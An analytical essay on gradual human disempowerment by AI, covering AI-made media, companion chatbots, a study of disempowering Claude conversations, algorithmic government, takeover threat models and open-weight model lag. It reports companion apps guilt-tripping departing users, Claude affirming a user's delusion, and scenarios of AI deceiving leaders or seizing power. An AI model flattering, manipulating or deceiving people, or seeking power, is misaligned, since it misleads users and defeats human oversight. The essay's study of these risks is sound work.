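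AI could weaken this limit because it can write, recommend and pass on ideas without relying on people to spread them. Suppose an idea has *N* followers. Each year a follower recruits *b* others on average, and a fraction *d* of followers die or drop out. If *d* is greater than *b*, the idea eventually dies out. But if AI systems also recruit *a* people a year, regardless of how many followers there are, the number of followers changes by (*b* − *d*)*N* + *a* each year and settles at *a*/(*d* − *b*). With *b* = 0.3, *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 100,000, the idea keeps 500,000 followers indefinitely instead of dying out.

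Someone has to pay for the AI, though, and few companies would keep promoting an idea that bankrupted their customers. So the limit would weaken most in an economy that no longer needed prosperous customers. It was never a strong limit, since Nazism killed millions of people in the 12 years before it destroyed the state that had adopted it.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalisation. The paper's best example of an idea that spreads partly through machines is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data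 of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, readily take on the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

In the milder outcome they describe, human culture would flourish but matter less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the states they live in. In the severe outcome, AI systems would make culture mainly for each other, and people would no longer understand or benefit from it.

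### How much of the media AI makes

AI may already write about half of new articles on the web. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between 2020 and May 2025. The share written mostly by AI reached about half in late 2024 and then levelled off. But Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results, so AI writing probably makes up much less of what people read than of what websites publish.

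The gap is wider in music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that 34% of the tracks it received each day were entirely AI-generated. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer thought up to 70% of that came from bots playing tracks to collect royalties fraudulently.

American newspapers use less AI than the web as a whole. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles from about 1,500 newspapers and estimated that about 9% were at least partly written by AI. They checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found a disclosure of AI use in only five.

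Detectors make mistakes, and none of these figures shows who chose the subject or the argument. A reporter who uses a model to tidy up a draft still does most of the job. AI may be gaining more influence over what people read by summarising what others wrote. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that six in ten American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, and 13% get news from chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A summary can leave out what a reader most needed to know, even if people wrote all of its sources.

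### Companions

Estimates of how many people use AI for company range from 4% to 72%, largely because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 4% of American adults use chatbots for "companionship" and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts emotional or social use at 27% of American adults who are online. The 72% figure comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, as described in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, and includes teenagers who had tried an AI companion only once.

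*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must have had one too. These users were lonelier than other young people, but Gallup couldn't tell whether the AI made them lonely or they turned to it because they already were.

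Loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. 404 Media describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness. Feeling less connected to others can also predict later reliance on AI companions, according to *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), which cites research by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn.

Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, and so far they have found little benefit or harm from chatbot companions. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had 296 first-term students spend two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger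 beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). New students are surrounded by possible friends, though, so the result might differ for someone who is housebound.

A larger study tested how an AI's friendliness affects its users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a list of numbers, *v*, that makes a model behave more like a friend, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. As the model ran, they added a multiple of *v* to its internal numbers *h*, giving *h* + λ*v*. The model was very friendly with λ at +1 and cold and formal at −1.

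About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 1,500 others had just one conversation. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after 20 sessions the gap was only 4 points. Users of the friendly versions were still about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. So people can become more attached to a companion while enjoying it less, though the effect here was small.

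Using an AI companion doesn't always lead to dependence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had some of their 183 participants chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days while the rest played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But the same review describes an audit in which five of six companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. These tactics kept people talking longer, so a company that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to use them.

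*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI could gradually replace human confidants. In two of its experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, before researchers randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had preferred the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their initial preference. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

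These studies measured what people said they would prefer, and people may behave differently when a friend is available. But a preference that grows with use could make AI a common confidant even if few people set out to replace their friends.

### Advice from Claude

AI companions matter for the wider argument partly because people act on their advice. The Korean article *"I Like You Better Than People"* (Kim Da-un, 2026) reports a Korean survey of 1,110 young job-seekers. Of those who used generative AI, 70% had confided in it, and 76% of those who confided had acted on its advice. Asked whom they turned to first with a problem, 31% said friends, 26% said AI and 18% said family.

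In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that such advice disempowers people. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, leads them to judgements that don't fit their own values, or leads them to act against those values.

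A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- **Beliefs.** In a severe case, Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- **Value judgements.** In a severe case, the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude.
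- **Actions.** In a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Together, they occurred in at most about 1 in 700 conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day for beliefs alone. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

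The false beliefs usually came from the user rather than Claude. For example, a user would suggest that relatives were spying on them, Claude would agree emphatically, and the user would build on its answer. In the cases about actions, people often asked Claude to write complete messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

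Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed high when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. Training models on user ratings can therefore reward answers that mislead people. When the researchers tested one of Anthropic's models of user preferences, it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

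The exact rates may be inaccurate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The study also didn't track people across conversations, so it can't show whether many users have one bad conversation each or a few have hundreds. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or their reasons for giving ratings had changed.

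### Officials who still make the decision

People can't ignore a decision about their benefits the way they can ignore a chatbot's advice. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. An official reviewed each flagged claim, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the official got no information about why the model had given it a high score. This made it hard for officials to use their power to overrule the model well. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh rules were also to blame, since a small error could mean repaying a whole year's benefit.

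Australia's "Robodebt" scheme removed most human checks, though it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits while out of work for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money. The government unlawfully claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

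Judges have kept more control. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a computed risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases before trial, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The use of language models in courts can begin less formally. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the rulings and said the drafts had not gone through the usual review.

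The most publicised use of AI in government is largely symbolic. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025 and said it would oversee public contracts, but the decree left Rama responsible for the system. Routine uses may matter more. The British government has built a tool called Consult that sorts public responses to policy proposals into themes. In its first live test, for the Scottish government, its results largely matched the officials' own analysis. People also use AI to write to the authorities. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator by late 2024. A complaint could therefore be written with one model and sorted by another before any official reads it.

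### When delegating becomes losing influence

Most people who use AI in these ways choose to, and many think it helps them. In the Elon survey that Kim reported on, half of those who used chatbots for personal or emotional questions said it made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore consistently said that AI had given them more control over their lives. Four of the nine researchers work at Google, which sells a chatbot, but there is no reason to doubt that users said this. It is harder to know whether they were right, because the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied too.

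Handing over a task can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. By their definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The careers charity 80,000 Hours suggests that some futures run by benevolent AI could even look like a utopia. People might reasonably choose such a future, but they would need to be able to change their minds if the AI turned out to be less benevolent than they thought.

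*Beyond Feeling Better* offers a usable test for personal advice. Relying on AI preserves people's autonomy if they freely ask for or endorse the guidance, their own goals direct it, and they evaluate the result before adopting it. Someone who asks for a break-up message and sends it unread meets only the first condition. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also argues that having the final say isn't enough. Its criteria also include whether people can revise an earlier instruction and keep authority over how the AI carries it out.

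An official's influence is easier to measure. Let *c* be the share of a model's wrong recommendations that the official overrules, and *f* the share of its right ones. If both are 5%, the official is no better than chance at spotting the model's mistakes, and the review adds nothing. If *c* is 80% and *f* is 5%, the official is correcting most of the mistakes. A benefits office could estimate both by mixing test cases with known answers into the official's work. The overall rate of overruling would not be enough, because a low rate could mean that the model is accurate or that the official is inattentive.

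Across a whole society, the line depends on how hard it is to refuse AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect refusing to get harder as more of social life passes through AI, until people need it to take part in some areas of culture, much as they need a lawyer to deal with the courts. About half of American adults still never used a chatbot in February 2026, so people could evidently manage without one. By contrast, Dutch parents could not refuse the model that selected their claims.

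## Whether the process would end in catastrophe or be stopped

People who lose influence in one part of society usually try to regain it through another. Workers who can't bargain with their employer vote for a higher minimum wage, and citizens whose government ignores them go to the newspapers. If this kept working, people could undo much of the harm from being replaced by AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it might not, because the links that let one part of society correct another can also spread the harm.

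### How one loss could cause another

One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which for decades spent its profits on influencing governments and public attitudes. A company that sells AI workers could do the same, lobbying for looser rules and advertising until replacement seemed normal. Looser rules and public acceptance would raise its profits, which would pay for more lobbying.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. A government might protect people from manipulative AI by deciding what AI may tell them, but it would then have more control over what they believe about the government. A country might instead let citizens vote directly on more laws, which would give more power to anyone who could manipulate them.

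But efforts to reduce smoking went better than the argument suggests. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12% did in 2022, after decades of taxes, advertising bans and lawsuits. Tobacco companies delayed the decline, and an enormous number of people died as a result, but the companies couldn't prevent it, partly because they didn't control the doctors, judges and legislators who acted against them. A company whose models advised all of those people would be harder to stop.

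Losses that reinforce each other don't have to grow without limit. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on some 100-point scale, and this causes a further loss elsewhere that is *r* times as large, which causes another *r* times as large again. If *r* is below 1, the total loss is

10(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.5 people lose 20 points, and at 0.9 they lose all 100. If protests and regulation cut *r* from 0.9 to 0.6, the total loss falls to 25. So the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, which nobody has measured. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how complicated laws are becoming. One of them, Deger Turan, is helping to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, according to an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025 with another co-author,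 the computer scientist David Duvenaud.

### From relative to absolute disempowerment

Duvenaud expects a comfortable and possibly long period first. In Robert Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud imagines people enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling in size. Eventually land, energy or some other basic resource becomes scarce, and people have to compete with machines for it.

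Energy use gives a rough idea of how long that might take. The world uses about 20 terawatts. A hundred times as much would be slightly over 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. To supply it, solar panels that turned a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover at least a fifth of all land. Energy use would take about 156 years to grow a hundredfold at 3% a year, and about 18 years at 30%. It may grow much more slowly than output, and nuclear power would need far less land. Still, the calculation suggests that people would face this kind of competition within a few decades only if growth matched the highest forecasts.

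A shortage would make people poor only if prices rose faster than their incomes. Suppose a family receives $300,000 a year and spends $30,000 of it on housing, food and energy. If its income grows by 5% a year and the prices of those necessities rise by 20% a year, the same necessities will take its whole income after about 17 years. If its income also grows by 20% a year, it will never have to cut back.

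Absolute disempowerment therefore requires several more things to go wrong. The machine economy has to keep growing until it competes for the land that people use. Most people's incomes have to fall behind, which needn't happen if they own shares in the machines or receive a fixed percentage of output through taxes. Governments also have to let the land go to the highest bidder, although many already protect farmland and parks from developers.

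Kulveit and colleagues expect such protections to come under pressure because they reduce output, and countries that give up less output may become more powerful. Duvenaud adds that people might come to see the protections as selfish, since the acre that houses one family could instead hold the computers for millions of digital minds. But Duvenaud has no decisive argument that people would lose everything, and accepts that they might keep "some small rent forever".

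Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that markets might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. This adds little to the argument, because supplying billions of people would remain profitable unless they had already become poor.

### Who would own the machines

No country lets an AI own property, so whatever AI systems earn belongs to people. Even if wages fell to nothing, somebody would still collect the profits. The economic part of the argument therefore leads most naturally to a small number of people becoming very rich, and something else would have to happen for them to lose power too.

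Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the owners will lose control anyway. He argues that people who insist on overseeing their AI's decisions will lose out to people who let it act alone, and that some people will deliberately make their AI fully independent. The first point is plausible, but competition only rewards owners for letting an AI run the business. It isn't clear why it would also reward them for letting the AI keep the profits, since shareholders already collect dividends from companies they know almost nothing about.

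Duvenaud's best example of owners losing out is the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. This is good evidence that property doesn't guarantee influence, but poor evidence that owners end up destitute, since most aristocratic families stayed far richer than their neighbours.

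The same example can support the opposite conclusion, that losing relative power needn't be bad. Few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, which left most aristocrats comfortable and, in the long run, nearly everyone else better off. People might likewise own a shrinking share of a growing economy and live on their investments and pensions, as retired people do. If AI systems turned out to be conscious, their interests might matter too, and a future they largely ran could be a good one.

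However, retired people's property is safe because courts and police protect it, and by then courts and police might depend on AI. Retired people would then keep their property only if whoever controlled the machines continued to respect it, even though they could easily take it. Duvenaud thinks people should stay in control so that they can decide what future they want. That seems sensible whatever one believes about AI consciousness, because people can give up control later but may never get it back once they lose it.

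### Whether the people at the top would let it happen

Suppose engineers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers or users intend. The politicians and chief executives in charge of the leading AI systems could then ask honest AI advisers what was likely to happen. These leaders would have strong reasons to keep their own power, and there might be few enough of them to make a deal.

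A simple game shows when such a deal would hold. Suppose two rival governments each gain 3 a year if both limit replacement, and 1 a year if neither does. A government that breaks the deal gains 5 in the first year, then only 1 a year once its rival responds. So breaking the deal gains an extra 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. If each government values next year's gains at δ times this year's, keeping the deal is worthwhile when

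2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.5

Most governments care about next year at least half as much as this year, so the deal should hold. It could still fail if a one-year lead were enough to win permanently, or if neither side could tell whether the other was cheating. Mowshowitz thinks limiting the use of AI would be much harder than pausing its development, because every country, company and individual that could gain from using it would have a reason to resist.

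If the leaders kept control, they would probably keep their power while everyone else lost theirs. If they lost control because their AI advisers deceived them, the cause would be misaligned AI, which safety researchers already study. So most plausible versions of the argument that every human will lose power depend on misaligned AI.

The argument still explains how power could end up with a few people without anyone plotting to seize it. It also identifies a danger from AI that is only mildly misaligned, such as a model that is accurate about anything its users can check but too reassuring about everything else. Developers might fix this by using capable models to improve alignment, but they would have less reason to do so if customers liked the reassurance.

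Ordinary people would have AI advisers too. An aligned assistant could warn its user that a new law would weaken their rights, and help them object to it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this was the biggest reason for hope, but he had two doubts. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as many did before the First World War. And governments might not let citizens have AI that was fully on their side. They already have good reasons to stop AI from helping people build bombs, and might also stop it from helping them organise an effective protest.

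Good advice also has to be welcome, and the Claude users who were happy with their false beliefs might not have wanted a model to contradict them.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline. He finds it implausible that society would slide into catastrophe without serious conflict, because people act on what they expect to happen. When depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and so cause the failure. Fear of mass replacement could instead prevent it, by provoking strikes and new laws. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists.

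The criticism is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI income and cultural opposition to AI. The disagreement is about whether resistance would work. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and think AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they became effective.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. The farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s had more success, though many were transported to Australia. Farmers, who still needed labourers for the harvest, were slow to bring the machines back, and for this reason the historians Eric Hobsbawm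 and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the riots were the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

Resistance will also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's stronger protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control AI and public discussion of it more tightly. These differences make a single worldwide slide less likely, but they would protect people in cautious countries only if countries that adopt AI faster couldn't overpower or impoverish them. Jedlička also accepts that a government might crush an uprising and become stronger as a result.

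In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that democracy would stop the worst economic outcomes. Barak considers a "permanent underclass" untenable as long as people can vote, because neither main American party has many principled believers in completely free markets, and voters of both share a dislike of AI. But Barak, like Forethought, worries that loyal AI officials could weaken democracy, and adds that courts and legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

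Duvenaud doubts that voting would be enough to stop the process, even in a working democracy. He expects that politicians would all promise to protect jobs, but competition with other countries would leave them no practical way to do so, and voters would be disappointed every time. This seems too pessimistic, because governments can tax automation or require a licensed human for certain jobs. These measures would slow growth somewhat, and how much growth governments would give up probably depends on how threatened they feel by their rivals.

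Duvenaud also expects politics to become more bitter. If most people lived on a universal basic income, one group could get more only by persuading the government to give another group less. If 30% or 40% of people had no work, they could protest full time, and the government might restrict their freedoms to keep order. Alaska offers some evidence on the first point. It has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and arguments over its size have dominated the state's budget debates since 2016. But Alaska is still a democracy, and because everyone gets the same amount, no group can raise its dividend at another's expense.

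### What the backlash has changed so far

Opinion polls support Barak's claim about voters. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried. But a poll about feelings doesn't show how much of a rise in prices or loss of growth people would accept to keep humans in particular jobs.

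Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress hasn't passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would slow the arrival of more capable models but wouldn't stop companies from replacing people with the models they already have.

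Narrower efforts have done more to change how companies use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a three-year contract that barred studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-written text as a writer's source material. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Local opposition has also slowed data-centre construction. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

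These successes protected particular jobs and places, but there is little sign that they slowed replacement overall. As of August 2026, Jedlička judged that protests were too small to stop AI from spreading but might grow, partly because the people now at risk include skilled professionals who may be better at organising.

The screenwriters, like the farm labourers of the 1830s, had leverage because their employers still needed them. A later backlash is less likely to stop replacement, because people will be angriest after many of them have lost their jobs, when a strike will do less damage.

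A gradual process should give people time to notice it and respond, but they may respond slowly. Barak points out that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI's effects may look more like climate change because they are diffuse and politically contested. The point of no return could also come long before the worst harm. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who thought in early 2025 that an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. Those were guesses, but they illustrate how a society could pass the point of no return while most of its people were still living well.

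### How smaller harms could combine

Replacement would happen alongside other effects of AI. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers what might happen if AI also brought more cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and dangerous weapons. In a polycrisis, harms interact to cause much more damage than the sum of what each would cause alone.

Suppose a government can deal with 100 units of trouble a year, and cyberattacks and mass unemployment each bring 60. The government could handle either alone, but together they leave 20 units unaddressed. If unrest over unemployment also cuts the government's capacity to 80, the unaddressed amount rises to 40.

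Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes four ways in which harm from AI could reduce a society's capacity to respond:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, especially if they leave many ambitious people who can't get into the elite and want to overthrow it.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and public patience, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can buy their way out of many of the problems, so those with the most power to act have less reason to.
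- Disinformation and rapid change make it harder to agree on what is wrong.

A society in this condition might let a small group take control, or hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could steer the result. A power-seeking AI could also take over more easily, since it would need less skill to defeat a divided government and might already run much of the country. Duvenaud likewise thinks the most likely future is that people lose influence gradually for a while, and then a coup or an AI takeover finishes the process quickly. So even if gradual disempowerment rarely led to catastrophe by itself, it could make other catastrophes more likely.

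Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. The paper deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and mostly sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. One harm can also prevent others, since a serious accident might lead to strict regulation that prevents several worse accidents.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through this kind of combination, which the essay calls a "hot mess". In one of its scenarios, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Companies reserve their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that used AI, the American government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. Public resistance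 helps cause the disaster in this scenario, so the conflict that Jedlička says is missing could make the outcome worse as well as better.

### What the probability estimates rest on

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the chance of "doom" by 2100 was about 70% to 80%. He defines doom as a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, and his estimate covers every route to it, including a sudden AI takeover. A future in which more competitive beings replaced humanity would count as doom even if some of them were interesting. If a flourishing society of such beings counted as a good outcome, his estimate would fall to 5% or 10%. Most of the original figure therefore depends on his judgement about which futures are good. He also said he had "very weak intuitions" about whether competition would win in the end.

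In 2024, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave an estimate more specific to gradual replacement. He put a 50% chance on people slowly handing control of the Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. He added a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AGI systems, for a total of 85%. Critch explains how extinction might happen, but both percentages are personal judgements.

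Surveys of experts give lower numbers but have other problems. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. When they asked a different group how likely the same outcome was specifically because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes together, so the wording of the question seems to have affected the answers as much as anything the researchers knew. Neither question was about gradual replacement.

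There is no record of similar cases to check these figures against. But if people reach absolute disempowerment by way of relative disempowerment, absolute disempowerment can't be the more likely of the two. It is probably much less likely, because it also requires shortages, incomes that fail to keep up and governments that don't step in.

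## How open models affect the cost and speed of replacement

Mass replacement could happen even if every AI model were closed. Open weights first affect the second link in the argument, whether employers adopt AI, because a downloaded model may be cheaper, more private and easier to adapt than a closed one. The effect is larger if open models can do the same work as closed ones, which the best of them nearly could in 2026.

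### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a length of time. An open model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when a closed model first scored at least as high. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied this measure to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines about ten tests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, matched the closed model GPT-5.4, which had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored only 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

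The lag of open models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months on its own index between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The lag also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven for cyberattack skills. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the British government's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

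The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on private tests is probably closer to what an employer would notice.

Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number can also hide large differences between skills. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But the Korean forum post *Kimi K3.1 Pro Released* (2026) lists a score of 39.4% on a set of very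 hard academic questions, where a closed rival got 65.8%, and 31.5% against 65.0% on rebuilding whole programs. Anthropic then released a newer closed model, Fable 5.2, in November. A lag of four to ten months seems a fair estimate for most work, though open models are level with closed ones on some skills and much further behind on others.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched the original Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its 2.8 trillion weights later that month. In August another Chinese company, Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights. The table compares both models with the two leading closed models of that summer. The scores come from Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, and the list prices come from Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) and LLMBase's *GLM 5.3*. Prices are per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

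| Model | GDPval-AA | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam | Input / output price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 1769 | 48.2 | 28.5 | $1.40 / $4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 1682 | 46.7 | 27.6 | $3 / $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 1743 | 46.2 | 23.8 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 1730 | 45.8 | 28.6 | $5 / $30 |

GDPval-AA compares models' work on tasks from real occupations. Its scores work like chess ratings, so with a 26-point lead over Fable 5, GLM-5.3 should win about 54% of direct comparisons. The other two tests cover business workflows and long tasks on a computer. Z.ai ran most of its tests itself, but Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA.

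*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Fable 5 completed 39.5% of tasks in Z.ai's own coding test, compared with 34.5% for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 generated about 75,000 tokens per task, and Fable 5 about 57,000. At list prices, that output cost $0.33 per task for GLM-5.3 and $2.85 for Fable 5. Dividing by the success rates gives about $0.96 and $7.22 per completed task, ignoring the cost of input.

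Kimi K3 had a smaller price advantage than earlier open models. Pioneer's *Closing the Gap* reports that it cost $0.95 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. Its list price was more than three times that of Moonshot's previous model. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also raised its prices by 10% in April while publishing new weights. The best open models are large and expensive to run, so they may not keep the enormous price advantage of earlier ones.

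### How distillation spreads capability

Open models may stay close to the frontier partly through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns as it would from human text, except that the teacher wrote the text. A closed teacher usually provides only finished answers. With an open teacher, the student can also learn from the probability *q*ᵢ that the teacher gives each possible next token *i*, by minimising

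*L* = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the student's own probability for that token. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "vehicle" 35%, the student learns that both fit, while a finished answer would contain only one of them.

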